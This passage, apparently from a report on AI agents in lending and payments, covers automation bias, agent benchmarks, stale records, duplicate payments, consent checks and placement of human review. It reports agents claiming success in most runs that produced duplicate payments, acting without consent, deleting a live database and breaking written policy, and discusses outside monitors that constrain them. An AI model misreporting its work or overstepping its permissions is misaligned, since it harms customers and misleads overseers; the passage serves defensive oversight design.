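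Little of this usage data concerns finance. Software engineering made up almost half of a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, while finance made up no more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Anthropic's model made these judgements from the information it had about each action, so it could have missed a loan officer who checked the result later.

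### What bank staff say about missed errors

Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that employees will stop noticing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals at institutions ranging from community banks to some of the largest in the country.

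In a summary of the results, Wolters Kluwer (2026) describes automation bias as the leading human-centred AI risk, ahead of staff incentives and skills gaps. Respondents considered AI more likely to harm customers in debt collection than in underwriting, by more than 10 percentage points. A duplicate could also do the most direct damage in collection, because an agent might pursue the woman in the loan example for a second car loan that doesn't exist.

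These are opinions about risk, and they don't measure how many errors anyone missed. A bank with inattentive reviewers could easily report less concern than a bank that tests its reviewers.

Chief risk officers gave a similar picture in a survey by ProSight, a financial industry association. According to ProSight's *AI in risk management from pilots to production*, 27 percent said problems with data quality and availability were holding back wider use of AI, and only 12 percent called their AI governance highly developed. One risk officer at a large bank stressed "ensuring there is a human in the loop". Given the results of the experiment with Anthropic's testers, that is not much reassurance without a measured catch rate.

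Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have studied the problem and recommend "beneficial friction", meaning steps that deliberately slow people down (Martin, 2026, *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI*). They say it helps staff avoid relying too much on AI and make better decisions as well as faster ones. This is a notable position for a lender, because banks usually adopt AI to remove delays. Where the bank puts the friction would matter a great deal. Requiring the officer to enter the date of the pay slip would make them find the fault, whereas a pause before they can click "approve" would give them time to think about the ratio.

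### How far lenders let agents decide alone

Lenders mostly describe using agents to prepare decisions. TD's agent gathers documents and verifies data, and First Internet Bank used agents to shorten a compliance review. Neither use involves an agent approving a loan by itself. A survey by the American Bankers Association, a US trade group for banks, found that banks are adopting AI "unevenly, cautiously and with a strong emphasis on governance", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Many banks still consider avoiding AI altogether riskier than adopting it, because they fear falling behind and depending more on suppliers.

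Advisers to banks describe a similar division of labour for existing loans. In *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026), Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly says that banks use AI to update borrowers' credit scores and the value of collateral, and to match terms across loan documents. People still decide how much money to set aside for loans that may not be repaid, partly because regulators and auditors need to see how the bank arrived at the figure.

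This arrangement gives AI much of the work of replacing stale records. That could be an improvement, since few banks would pay staff to look up every property's value each month. But the person who signs off on the final figure may then be relying on updates that nobody has checked. Nachand told Lugo that he had not seen a bank correct its financial statements because of bad data linked to an AI model that estimates loan losses. He added that any data problems could just as easily come from manual entry. However, restating financial results is a major step, and a few hundred wrong property values would probably not lead to one.

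Surveys by companies that sell AI suggest wider use. SAS and Microsoft, which both supply AI software to banks, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries with the research firm FT Longitude. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 41 percent said they already used agentic AI for decision-making. That figure could include banks whose agents only collect pay slips for a loan officer, so the share that let agents decide may be lower.

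In the same survey, 76 percent expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. If this forecast is right, many banks have yet to reach that point. The suppliers sell products for both autonomous decisions and AI governance, so they have an interest in making the change look inevitable and in pointing out that only 18 percent of banks have fully working AI governance.

All such answers are less reliable because, according to Gibson, 92 percent of survey respondents said that at least one language model at their bank had been developed or was running outside the formal governance framework. A head of risk may sincerely report that agents only prepare files when a team in another department has already let an agent change them.

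Hong Kong's regulator has better information about the banks in its trial programme, where most use cases in the second round explored agents. But these were trials, so they don't show how many loans agents approved for actual customers. A supervisor could find out by asking each lender how many credit decisions in the past month took effect without an employee opening them first.

### Agents among outdated and conflicting records

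If people rarely notice faults while overseeing an agent, the agent might do the checking itself. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks between 7 November and 2 December 2026. An AI judge graded 90 of the tasks, each of which came with a folder of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and other documents. The median folder held 188 files. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that most tasks included a complication, such as an outdated record, conflicting information or two accounts that looked alike.

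Koc and colleagues ran each model in up to five harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and take actions. An attempt passed only if it met every correctness and safety requirement.

| Model | Average share of attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% |
| All combinations of model and harness | 42.9% |

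These averages combine three settings for how much reasoning a model does. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4 percent of its attempts at its highest setting, the best result overall, but only about half at its lowest. A lender that chose the cheapest setting for routine files could therefore lose much of the agent's ability to handle messy files.

Agents can fail a task even when they make the right choice, so a pass rate of around 60 percent does not mean that they miss 40 percent of outdated records. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group. A saved listing showed one venue as open, but an email confirmed that it was closed that evening for a private event. Another restaurant had two branches with similar names in different places. Agents chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts (98 percent), but only 220 attempts passed, mostly because the agents did not name all the files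 that supported their choice in the others.

That requirement is rather strict for someone planning dinner, but a lender would have good reason to insist on it. If an agent writes "income verified" without naming the pay slip, the next reviewer has nothing to check, even if the agent picked the right figure.

The restaurant task is also easier than the loan file in one respect. The restaurant agent had an email that contradicted the old listing, but none of the documents the lending agent is allowed to use contradicts the old income figure.

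Agents did worse in a task involving a freight payment, where 340 of 846 attempts, or 40 percent, failed a key requirement. Koc and colleagues explain that the figure doesn't count payments made, and that an answer could fail just by leaving out a required step or piece of evidence. 林 (2026), in *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成*, therefore overstates the result by describing the failures in an earlier round of the test, also about 40 percent, as recommendations of duplicate or incorrect payments. The failure rate is still a warning for companies that want agents to pay invoices, because a missing step could be the one that would have revealed a duplicate payment.

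The test also covered information the agent should not pass on. In the earlier round, the agent did not recognise and withhold a bank security token in 18.6 percent of attempts at one task, according to 林. This is only loosely related to missing consent, where the agent must notice that a permission has expired, but both require the agent to refrain from something it is technically able to do.

Across all the tasks, 11 percent of the attempts that got everything factually right still broke a safety requirement. A lending agent would also be factually right but unsafe if it corrected the old income figure by reading the applicant's bank account without permission.

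The figures for safety failures may be somewhat too high. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, graded most of the work. Human annotators who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 90 percent overall, but confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had flagged.

Running the same agent several times would not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of its attempts. If every task were equally difficult and each attempt were independent, at least one attempt in a set of three would pass about 95 percent of the time. In fact, this happened in 75 percent of sets, and the agent failed all three attempts in the rest. A lender that compared three runs on the same file would therefore often be comparing three wrong answers. The agent passed all three attempts in 49 percent of sets, twice the rate expected under those assumptions, which suggests that it handles some kinds of task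 dependably.

The scores compare models with one another, so a lender can't use them to judge whether a clerk would have done better with the same 188 files. The models' 98 percent in the restaurant task is higher than most catch rates people achieved in experiments with planted errors. But an agent has to look at the opening hours to choose a restaurant, while a reviewer can approve a finished loan without looking at the pay slip. The tasks also come from requests to personal assistants, and such errands differ from regulated lending.

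Some tests are closer to a bank's work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents 507 tasks in business settings, including customer support at an online bank. Simulated customers often give incomplete information, and the test checks whether the agent updated the right records without changing any others. Koc and colleagues also describe AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows in which its designers planted misleading records.

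A lender should check any such test before relying on it, because the answer key can contain errors. For *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), researchers ran 24 models on 690 office tasks, such as updating customer records. They first had to correct errors in the original test's scoring and answer key.

A lender could plant faults in old applications and give the same files to its staff and its agent. It would learn which faults each catches and whether they miss the same ones.

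### What coding can and cannot show about lending

The decline in attention that Anthropic measured probably applies to loan officers too, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to code and fits older research on vigilance and rare targets. Developers were also more willing to challenge plans than single actions, and the same may be true of loan officers. An officer who sees "use the income from last year's enquiry" in a plan before the agent starts is more likely to object than one who sees a request to open a database.

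The catch rates themselves transfer much less well. A programmer who reads "delete" and the name of a live database knows enough to refuse the command, but a reviewer asked to approve recording an income of $5,200 can't tell from the request whether it is wrong unless it also shows the date of the pay slip.

Developers also get much faster feedback than loan officers. If an agent writes faulty code, a test may fail within minutes, and the developer can usually restore the earlier version. Developers learn which kinds of task the agent gets wrong and can adjust how closely they check. A loan officer who approves the invented application sees nothing wrong that week, and the agent can keep making the same mistake in the meantime. Once the lender has paid out the money, it can't simply undo the loan.

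Wrongful refusals are even harder to learn from. A lender may never find out that it turned away a creditworthy borrower, although a developer whose agent rejects good code will notice that the feature is missing.

Although the harm is delayed, all three faults are already in the invented file on the day the agent approves the loan, so a lender can check for them without waiting for the borrower to default.

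## Automatic checks before an agent acts

An AI agent acts by sending a request to another program, such as "open this bank connection" or "pay this supplier $4,800". A lender can have a small program check the request before it takes effect. This program looks up the relevant records, compares them with fixed rules, and either allows the request or refuses it and gives the agent a reason. These checks don't require an understanding of loans, but someone has to decide in advance which dates, records and permissions the program compares.

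### Age limits for each kind of data

The program can recognise a stale record only if the record includes the date on which each fact was true. For the income in the invented loan file, that is the date on the pay slip, not the date of the last save.

The lender then sets a maximum age for each kind of data. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested such limits with an agent that answered 180 questions about a simulated company's software licences. The system had built its copy of the data 28 days earlier. The table shows how many answers were true when the system last fetched the data but false by the time the agent gave them.

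| Kind of data | Maximum age | Outdated answers with regular refresh | Outdated answers without refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user is still active | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Who holds each licence | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

Contract terms caused no errors even though the copy was about four weeks old, because they rarely changed, while prices caused errors despite a weekly refresh. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend basing each limit on the data's measured rate of change rather than on how important the data seem.

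A lender can estimate a limit on the age of its data with a formula that *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) applies to the decisions of AI systems. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds after time t is e^(−λt). If applicants' incomes change at a rate of 0.2 times a year, a fourteen-month-old figure has a 79 percent chance of still being right, and a four-month-old figure has a 94 percent chance. A lender that wants this chance to be at least 95 percent would need a limit of about three months.

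One check at approval isn't enough. If the lender pays out the loan six weeks after approving it, the formula gives about a 2 percent share of incomes that will have changed in between, however fresh the records were at approval. The program should therefore check again just before the payment. Software can also watch for relevant news in the meantime. In tests by Merimi and colleagues, language models changed their decision in 91 to 100 percent of cases once they received the decisive news.

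When a record is too old, the program must get a new one from the original source, not from the customer database. Outside services can also return old copies. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's search service used copies it had fetched more than an hour earlier to answer questions about frequently changing web pages.

### Finding duplicates without merging different debts

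Exact matching treats two records as the same if certain fields are identical. It runs quickly and is easy to explain, but a rule that compares lenders' names and account numbers would miss the double car loan.

Probabilistic matching, which Fellegi and Sunter set out in 1969, combines the evidence from several fields. If the monthly payment is the same in 95 percent of true duplicates but in only 1 percent of pairs of different loans, a matching payment multiplies the odds of a duplicate by 95. If the opening date matches in 90 percent of duplicates and 0.1 percent of other pairs, a matching date multiplies the odds by 900. Account numbers often differ after a sale, so different numbers are only weak evidence against a duplicate and might multiply the odds by 0.8. If one pair in 1,000 is a duplicate before any fields are compared, these three results together bring the odds to about 68 to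 1 in favour of a duplicate.

The multiplication assumes that the fields match independently, but a couple who bought two identical cars on the same day would have two real loans that look like one. The lender therefore has to choose a threshold. A higher threshold misses more duplicates, while a lower one produces more false merges, which treat two separate debts or people as one.

*Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (Shaik, Sultana and Shaik, 2026) measures this trade-off on invented customer records from two merging companies, with duplicates and misleading near-duplicates planted among them. The table gives the results for company accounts.

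| Method | Merged pairs that were true duplicates | True duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| Probabilistic score | 99.9% | 76.9% |
| Both | 90.6% | 93.1% |

The exact rules caused most of the false merges. The accuracy of an exact rule depends on the field it matches, and one rule joined any two accounts with the same web domain, even though separate companies can share a domain.

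A program that merges records also needs a rule for which values to keep. Shaik and colleagues keep the most recently modified value. In the loan file, this rule could keep the agent's new $5,200 entry and discard a correct figure that someone saved last month. For a loan decision, it is safer to leave both records in place and flag them as a possible duplicate.

### A key that stops a payment from running twice

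An agent can also create a duplicate by repeating its own action. Suppose it sends a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies. The agent can't tell whether the bank received the request, so it may pay again.

To prevent duplicate payments, the sender usually attaches a unique label, called a key, to each payment. The bank carries out at most one payment per key. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the original result and moves no more money.

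In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine AI models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. The stronger models usually checked whether an action had gone through before repeating it. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs. But when the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs.

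After Li changed the services to accept a key with every action, the duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28 to 4 percent. Agents repeated 432 requests with the original key while the first attempt was still on its way, and none led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry. The surrounding software should therefore create the key and reuse it for retries, rather than leaving this to the agent.

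Waiting before a retry works well if the longest possible delay is short and known. In Li's test, where delays lasted up to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour still produced duplicates in 16 percent of runs. Agents that could use keys and did not wait produced duplicates in 8 percent.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for either method. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

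### Consent that the program reads at the moment of use

A consent check needs a record that software can read. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on robots, proposes storing who consented, which actions they allowed, where and for what period, what they excluded, and whether the permission may be passed on. By default, it may not be passed on. A lender could record a purpose instead of a place. In the loan example, the record would then state that the applicant allowed this lender, until a certain date, to read her transactions in order to assess this home loan.

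The program must read this record each time the agent tries to use the data, because the applicant can change her mind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another agent may continue as if it still had consent. A copy of the consent form from the start of the task would not show the withdrawal.

For *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built a monitor that checks consent and three other data protection rules before each action an agent takes. It accepts consent only from the system where customers opt in, so a message such as "I already agreed yesterday" does not count as consent. They tested the monitor on four agents, including one that opens bank accounts, using messages designed to provoke violations. Without the monitor, the bank agent acted without consent in every test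 of the consent rule.

Kahani and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked every violation and raised no false alarms when labels correctly identified the kind of personal data involved in each step. When they removed 10 percent of the labels, the monitor missed up to 12 percent of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, it raised false alarms in up to 16 percent of harmless conversations.

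The published consent rule checks only whether the customer agreed earlier in the session. It sets no end date for that consent, so it would accept the expired permission in the loan file. The lender would have to add an end date.

### The checks in order

The checks fit together in a fixed order. Consent comes early because fetching a newer record can itself require permission.

1. Read the request. It must name the action, the person or company concerned, the amount, the purpose and the source document behind each fact. Refuse it if anything is missing.
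2. Look up the permission for this action and purpose. Refuse the request if there is no permission, or if it has expired or the person has withdrawn it.
3. Compare the date of each source document with the age limit for that kind of data. If a document is too old, ask the original source for a new one, and treat this as a new request that starts at step 1.
4. Compare each debt, invoice or person with the existing records, and flag any pair that scores above the threshold.
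5. Recalculate the result with and without each suspected duplicate. Hold the request unless both versions meet the rule.
6. Check the request against the limits on amounts.
7. Attach the unique key. If time has passed, repeat steps 2 to 5. Then carry out the action and store the documents and results behind it.

In the loan file, the agent first asks to open the applicant's bank connection. In step 2, the program detects that the permission has expired and refuses the request before anyone has read the account.

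The agent then asks to approve the loan. At step 3, the income document is fourteen months old and the limit is four months, so the program asks the applicant for a new pay slip, which shows $3,900. Step 4 flags the two car loans as a possible duplicate. Step 5 gives a ratio of 50.3 percent with both loans and 40.5 percent with one. Both exceed the 40 percent limit, so the program holds the offer. The possible duplicate still has to be resolved, because the applicant is $400 a month over the limit with both loans but only $20 over with one.

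The program found the shorter hours only because the pay slip was too old. If the applicant had cut her hours last week and her latest pay slip were a month old, the file would have passed step 3.

### An invoice that arrives twice

In a second invented example, a company pays a cleaning firm $4,800 a month. The October invoice arrives by email as number 10482, and an agent pays it. A week later the same invoice arrives through the supplier's online portal as 10482-A, and the agent submits a request to pay that too.

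The request names a real supplier, a manager has approved the contract and the bank details are recent, so it passes the first three steps. An exact comparison of invoice numbers finds no match, but the probabilistic comparison at step 4 finds another invoice with the same supplier, amount and month of service, and almost the same number. The company owes either $4,800 or nothing, depending on whether the invoice is a duplicate, so the program holds the payment at step 5.

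The unique key might not have stopped the second payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a common way to build a key, in which software converts the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a time period into a short code. A different invoice number would change the content and produce a new key, so the bank would treat the two payments as unrelated. Even an identical request could get a new key if the agent retried it in the next time period.

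The company could instead build the key from the supplier, the contract and the month of service. Both versions of the October invoice would then have the same key. But if the firm did an extra clean in October, a legitimate second payment would also have that key, so the bank would not make that payment.

The program can raise false alarms. The November invoice has the same supplier and amount as an earlier one and differs mainly in the month. If the supplier leaves the month blank, the program may hold a valid invoice every month until someone adjusts the rule.

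Every two years, public bodies in Scotland submit payment records, and software compares them for signs of fraud and error. Audit Scotland asks for at least three financial years of supplier payments (*Counter fraud*). According to its report *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026), the latest exercise produced £1.1 million in savings from duplicate supplier payments. The bodies' ordinary controls had let these payments through.

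The matches also create a lot of work. SPT, the public transport authority for the Glasgow area, received 455 supplier payment matches in the 2022/23 exercise, and its review found no fraud. Across Scotland, the 2018/19 exercise produced 580,393 matches of all kinds and £15.3 million in recorded savings, according to SPT. That is about £26 per match. A check before payment would raise similar false alarms, and each one would also delay a supplier's payment.

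### Why the checks should sit outside the agent

If a lender relies on writing these rules into the agent's instructions, the agent has to remember and apply the right rule every time, and it often doesn't. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a fairly small AI model an airline's written policy and had it serve simulated customers. Of the booking changes it attempted, 66.3 percent broke the policy, or 36.8 percent under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation.

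Yu and colleagues then used a language model to turn the policy into fixed rules, which a separate program applied to each request. Violations fell to 2.6 percent. In an online shop, they fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, but its success over repeated attempts improved.

An outside program can also ignore the agent's own claims. Yu and colleagues' program relies only on what customers write and what other systems return, so it would not accept the agent's statement "income verified" as evidence of income. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested a case in which a customer gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with an outside check handled it correctly in all 16 attempts because the check read the booking itself, while agents without one succeeded at most once.

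Ordinary access rights can determine whether an agent may open bank connections. But as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains, they can't enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps, such as "Use this account only after the customer has agreed."

The checking program could itself be a language model. However, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends using fixed rules to assess an action's risk, with a language model's opinion as an optional addition.

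Fixed rules can still block requests they should allow. Reddy and colleagues checked each of their airline rules against the correct solutions. The cancellation rule blocked 161 requests, all of them correctly, while the baggage rule blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly. With four rules in place, an older, small model completed 42.0 percent of its tasks, up from 29.6 percent, but almost all of the gain came from the cancellation rule.

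Yu and colleagues found similar faults in rules that a language model had drafted. One rule required the agent to confirm the customer's identity before taking any action, which blocked the lookup needed to confirm it. A lender could make the same mistake with a consent rule that blocks the agent from asking for consent. Another rule refused 95.9 percent of the requests it covered in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. Yu and colleagues found this fault by running the rules on records of past work. A lender could run the same inexpensive test before any customer is affected.

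The lender must also decide what happens to a request if the checking program breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let the request through, which makes sense in an experiment that measures completed tasks. Stopping the request is safer when it involves a payment or a loan offer.

### Reducing the harm of what gets through

Some faults will pass every check, so the lender should also limit the damage from a single mistake. A limit on each payment is not enough if the agent can make hundreds of them. With a limit of $5,000 per payment and 200 payments a day, a faulty agent could still send out $1 million a day. A daily limit of $10,000 per supplier would reduce the loss from one repeated invoice to two payments of $4,800.

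Narrow permissions remove options the agent doesn't need. The lender could give the agent access to only one applicant's bank account and have that access end on the day her consent expires. The fault in the loan file would then be impossible, because the agent could no longer open the connection. AWS advises limiting a standing approval to a specific command or resource and making it revocable.

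Some restrictions also stop legitimate work. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients whom the customer had named or paid before. This rule blocked every attempt to trick the agent into paying an attacker's account. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill, as it does with every new supplier.

Delaying an action gives people and software time to notice a mistake. If the company in the invoice example paid all invoices ten days after they arrived, the second copy would come in before the first payment went out, and someone could compare the two copies. The data also gets older during the delay, so step 7 repeats the earlier checks.

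Reversible actions help most when the lender plans for them in advance. An agent can prepare a draft offer instead of a binding one, or add a new income figure beside the old one instead of overwriting it. A charge is harder to undo. Li counts a repeated charge as a duplicate even if the agent later corrects it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The customer may have missed a rent payment before the refund arrived.

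### What the checks cannot find

The procedure finds only faults that someone thought of. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be incorrect, and that a set of rules may be incomplete. The data behind a check can be incomplete too. Agencies use the US government's Do Not Pay system to screen payments before sending them. Ortiz (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that the system doesn't necessarily contain everything an agency needs to establish whether someone is eligible for a loan.

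Checks on whole batches can find some problems that nobody predicted in detail. Shaik and colleagues' system measures the share of contact updates in each hourly batch that have a blank email address, and holds the whole batch if that share is more than four standard deviations above normal. Any single record may have a blank address, but hundreds at once suggest that something has broken. A lender could monitor the share of expired permissions in the same way. If it suddenly fell to zero, the program might have stopped reading the dates correctly.

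An age limit on records works when the facts change slowly after a document is issued, but it does little when the document was wrong from the start. A pay slip from last week may be forged. In the Equifax scoring error, a lender that asked for a new score would still have received a wrong one.

Consent records have a similar weakness. A false entry by one of the U.S. Bank employees who opened unwanted accounts would pass step 2. Even if the applicant did give permission, she may have thought the lender would refuse her otherwise. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a stored date and purpose can't establish that. If she shares the account with her partner, the transactions also reveal his spending, and perhaps nobody asked him for permission.

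## Where to place human review in lending and operations

Automatic checks miss the faults that nobody wrote a rule for, so a person still needs to review some files, and a lender must decide which. In the theory examples, the invented lender's agent handles 10,000 files a day, 200 of them faulty, and its staff have 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, a day for review. They could spend that time approving every action the agent takes, approving only the riskiest actions, handling the cases it escalates, auditing completed decisions or answering people who object.

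The table compares these options, assuming that reviewers spend ten minutes on each file and catch 70 percent of the faulty ones they review. As before, the escalation flags pick out 80 percent of the faulty files. Large loans are faulty as often as small ones. Thirty refused applicants object each day, six of them because of a faulty record. Each objection takes half an hour to review, and the reviewer finds 90 percent of the faulty records because the applicant points out the entry in question.

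| Where staff review | Cases a day | Staff hours | Faults caught | Hours per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loan decision | 10,000 | 1,667 | 140 | 11.9 |
| The largest tenth of loans | 1,000 | 167 | 14 | 11.9 |
| Escalated files | 1,000 | 167 | 112 | 1.5 |
| A random audit sample | 200 | 33 | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| Objections | 30 | 15 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Catching a fault takes 11.9 hours of review when the files being checked are no more likely than average to be faulty. Escalation and objections take less time per fault because the files have already been singled out. But they miss different errors from the other three kinds of review, so the lender can't choose based on review time alone.

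### Approving every action

The table counts one review per loan, but an agent that asks permission for every step might make a dozen requests per loan. Even at 30 seconds each, those 120,000 requests a day would occupy 125 people full time.

An approval request can stop an error before it does harm, but only if the request shows the problem and someone reads it. Anthropic's professional testers rejected just 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands.

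Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, hypothesizes that when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more errors than approving each one. The paper reports no experiment on this. For the invented lender, whether it holds depends on how many faults staff miss when they review in a hurry. Staff who audit 1,000 files properly catch 14 faults, or 7 percent of the day's total. Staff who approve all 10,000 files in the same time have one minute for each, so the audit catches more only if they find less than 7 percent. The search formula predicted 11 percent for a one-minute review, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more requests. Either method could therefore catch more, and an audit has the added disadvantage of finding faults after the loan has gone out.

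### Approving only what exceeds a threshold

A threshold makes the agent wait for human review only before certain actions. Ghanem suggests five criteria for choosing them: how severe the harm would be, whether someone can undo the action, how much time there is to decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the information the agent acts on. Ghanem gives the most weight to reversibility, since a reversible mistake wastes money or time but can be corrected.

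The person who answers for the system then sets an "action envelope", a class of actions that the agent may take on its own within fixed limits. Staff audit a sample of these actions. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and if one can't wait, the agent isn't given the ability to take it. Replit made changes of this kind after its agent deleted a live database. According to Ghanem, it separated development data from live data, improved how it restores earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

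The lender can set the loan-size threshold for review to fit the staff it has. If the largest tenth of loans accounts for half the money lent, reviewing only those loans covers half the money with a tenth of the work of reviewing them all. Reviewers will miss faults in smaller loans, however often those faults recur.

Ghanem's criteria omit whether the affected person would notice the error, which matters in lending. In software operations, customers complain within hours if a database disappears. A borrower may not notice for a year that her lender used an old income figure, and she will probably never notice that it read her bank account after the permission expired.

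### Escalating uncertain or unusual cases

Escalation catches far more faults per hour than random review and gives reviewers more interesting work. In the example, 16 percent of the escalated files are faulty, compared with 2 percent of all files. Research on rare targets suggests that people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common. The field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu supports careful selection more generally, since its gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides.

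The weakness is the 40 faulty files that nobody flags. Training reviewers better doesn't help, because they never open these files. The loan file with the ratio of 37.7 percent could easily be among them. If staff find too many false alarms, the lender may also raise the threshold for flagging, and more faults will go unseen while the reviewers' catch rate stays the same.

### Auditing completed decisions

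An auditor draws completed decisions at random and rebuilds each one from the original documents. In the example, an audit of 200 files catches about three of the day's 200 faults, so it does little to protect individual applicants. But because any file can be selected, an audit can find kinds of error that no flag was designed to catch. It is also the only one of the five placements that gives the lender an error rate for all of its decisions.

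That rate is useful only if the organisation acts when it gets too high. In its *Human review* toolkit, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, tells organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error. It also suggests a "fall back", such as a return to manual review, if the system performs below that level, with an agreed period for developers to repair it.

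A lender could decide, for example, to stop automatic approvals if more than 1 percent of the decisions sampled in a month relied on faulty records. But it can return to manual review only if it still has people who know how to do it, so a lender that dismissed its clerks when it adopted the agent could not switch back.

### Reviewing a decision when the person objects

An applicant who objects to a decision knows things the lender doesn't, such as how many cars she owns. But the lender can't control how many people object, and it hears mostly from those who lost something. Even among them, many who are wrongly refused assume the refusal was right.

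Kerry Thornhill's response to the Hong Kong regulator, published on Contestability, follows one invented loan application through two disputes. The applicant, Mei Lau, earns HKD 24,000 a month in salary and HKD 6,000 from a continuing contract for services. The loan requires HKD 30,000 in eligible monthly income. A bank's AI agent refuses her without human approval.

In the first version, the agent wrongly labels the contract income as money that Mei moved from one of her accounts to another, so it doesn't count that income. Because the refusal notice tells her which kind of payment the bank left out, she can explain where the money came from. A reviewer, Alex Chan, reads the bank statements, the contract and the rule, then corrects the label and withdraws the reason for the refusal. Neither of them needs to know how the model works internally. If the notice had given only "insufficient income"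 as the reason, Mei would not have known which part of her HKD 30,000 income the bank had ignored.

In the second version, the agent makes no mistake. A different rule excludes contracts that either side can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's requires only 30. She accepts this but asks why a shorter notice period means none of the payment counts. Alex doesn't know the reason for the rule, so he asks the people who own the policy rather than present a guess as the bank's explanation. The refusal stands and her objection stays open, although the bank may later give a good reason and uphold the rule.

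The first dispute concerns a logic error that an ordinary reviewer can correct. In the second, Mei agrees with the sum, so checking it again would be useless. Alex can do his job without the power to change the policy, but the bank needs to send Mei's question to someone who has that power.

Thornhill proposes that the bank separately record what happened to the objection, whether the original reason still stands, and the final decision. In the first version, the bank has resolved the objection and withdrawn the reason, but it hasn't yet decided on the loan. A single entry reading "appeal upheld" would hide that Mei is still waiting. The case record would also link the evidence, the inquiry and the response to the original action, so that an auditor could later see whether twenty people had objected to the same rule.

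The response includes no bank test, customer study or cost figures. Such a route also fails if nobody reads the documents people send, as the Equifax disputes showed.

### A scheme for a lender

The hypothetical lender can combine these placements of human review by asking how large the harm would be, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the applicant would notice it.

| Agent's action | Harm if wrong | Can the lender undo it? | Would the applicant notice? | Human review |
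|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a newer pay slip | Small delay | Yes | Yes | None |
| Open a bank connection | Loss of privacy | No | Rarely | Audit sample, if software has confirmed the permission |
| Record income as verified | Spreads to later decisions | Yes, if it keeps the old entry | No | Audit sample |
| Approve a small loan | Moderate | Partly | Perhaps months later | Escalation and audit sample |
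| Make a binding home loan offer | Large | Hardly, after acceptance | Often too late | Approval every time |
| Refuse an application | Moderate to large | Yes, if it finds out quickly | She sees the refusal but may not see the error | Audit sample and objections |
| Change an age limit or a flagging threshold | Affects every later file | Only for future files | No | Decision by a named executive |

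An automated check suits the bank connection, even though nobody can undo the harm and the applicant would rarely notice it. Software can compare today's date with the expiry date more reliably than an officer who sees hundreds of such requests. A person adds more by checking a sample of the permissions on record to confirm that the applicants really gave them.

The last row follows Ghanem, who always reserves changes to the rules and the agent's limits for people. The agent may draft a new threshold but not adopt it. Otherwise, an agent with too many flagged files could change the threshold to flag fewer.

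The lender's 10,000 minutes a day might then go as follows.

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loan offers | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Escalated files | 700 | 10 | 7,000 |
| Sample of approvals | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Sample of refusals | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Objections | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Seeded faults | 10 | 10 | 100 |

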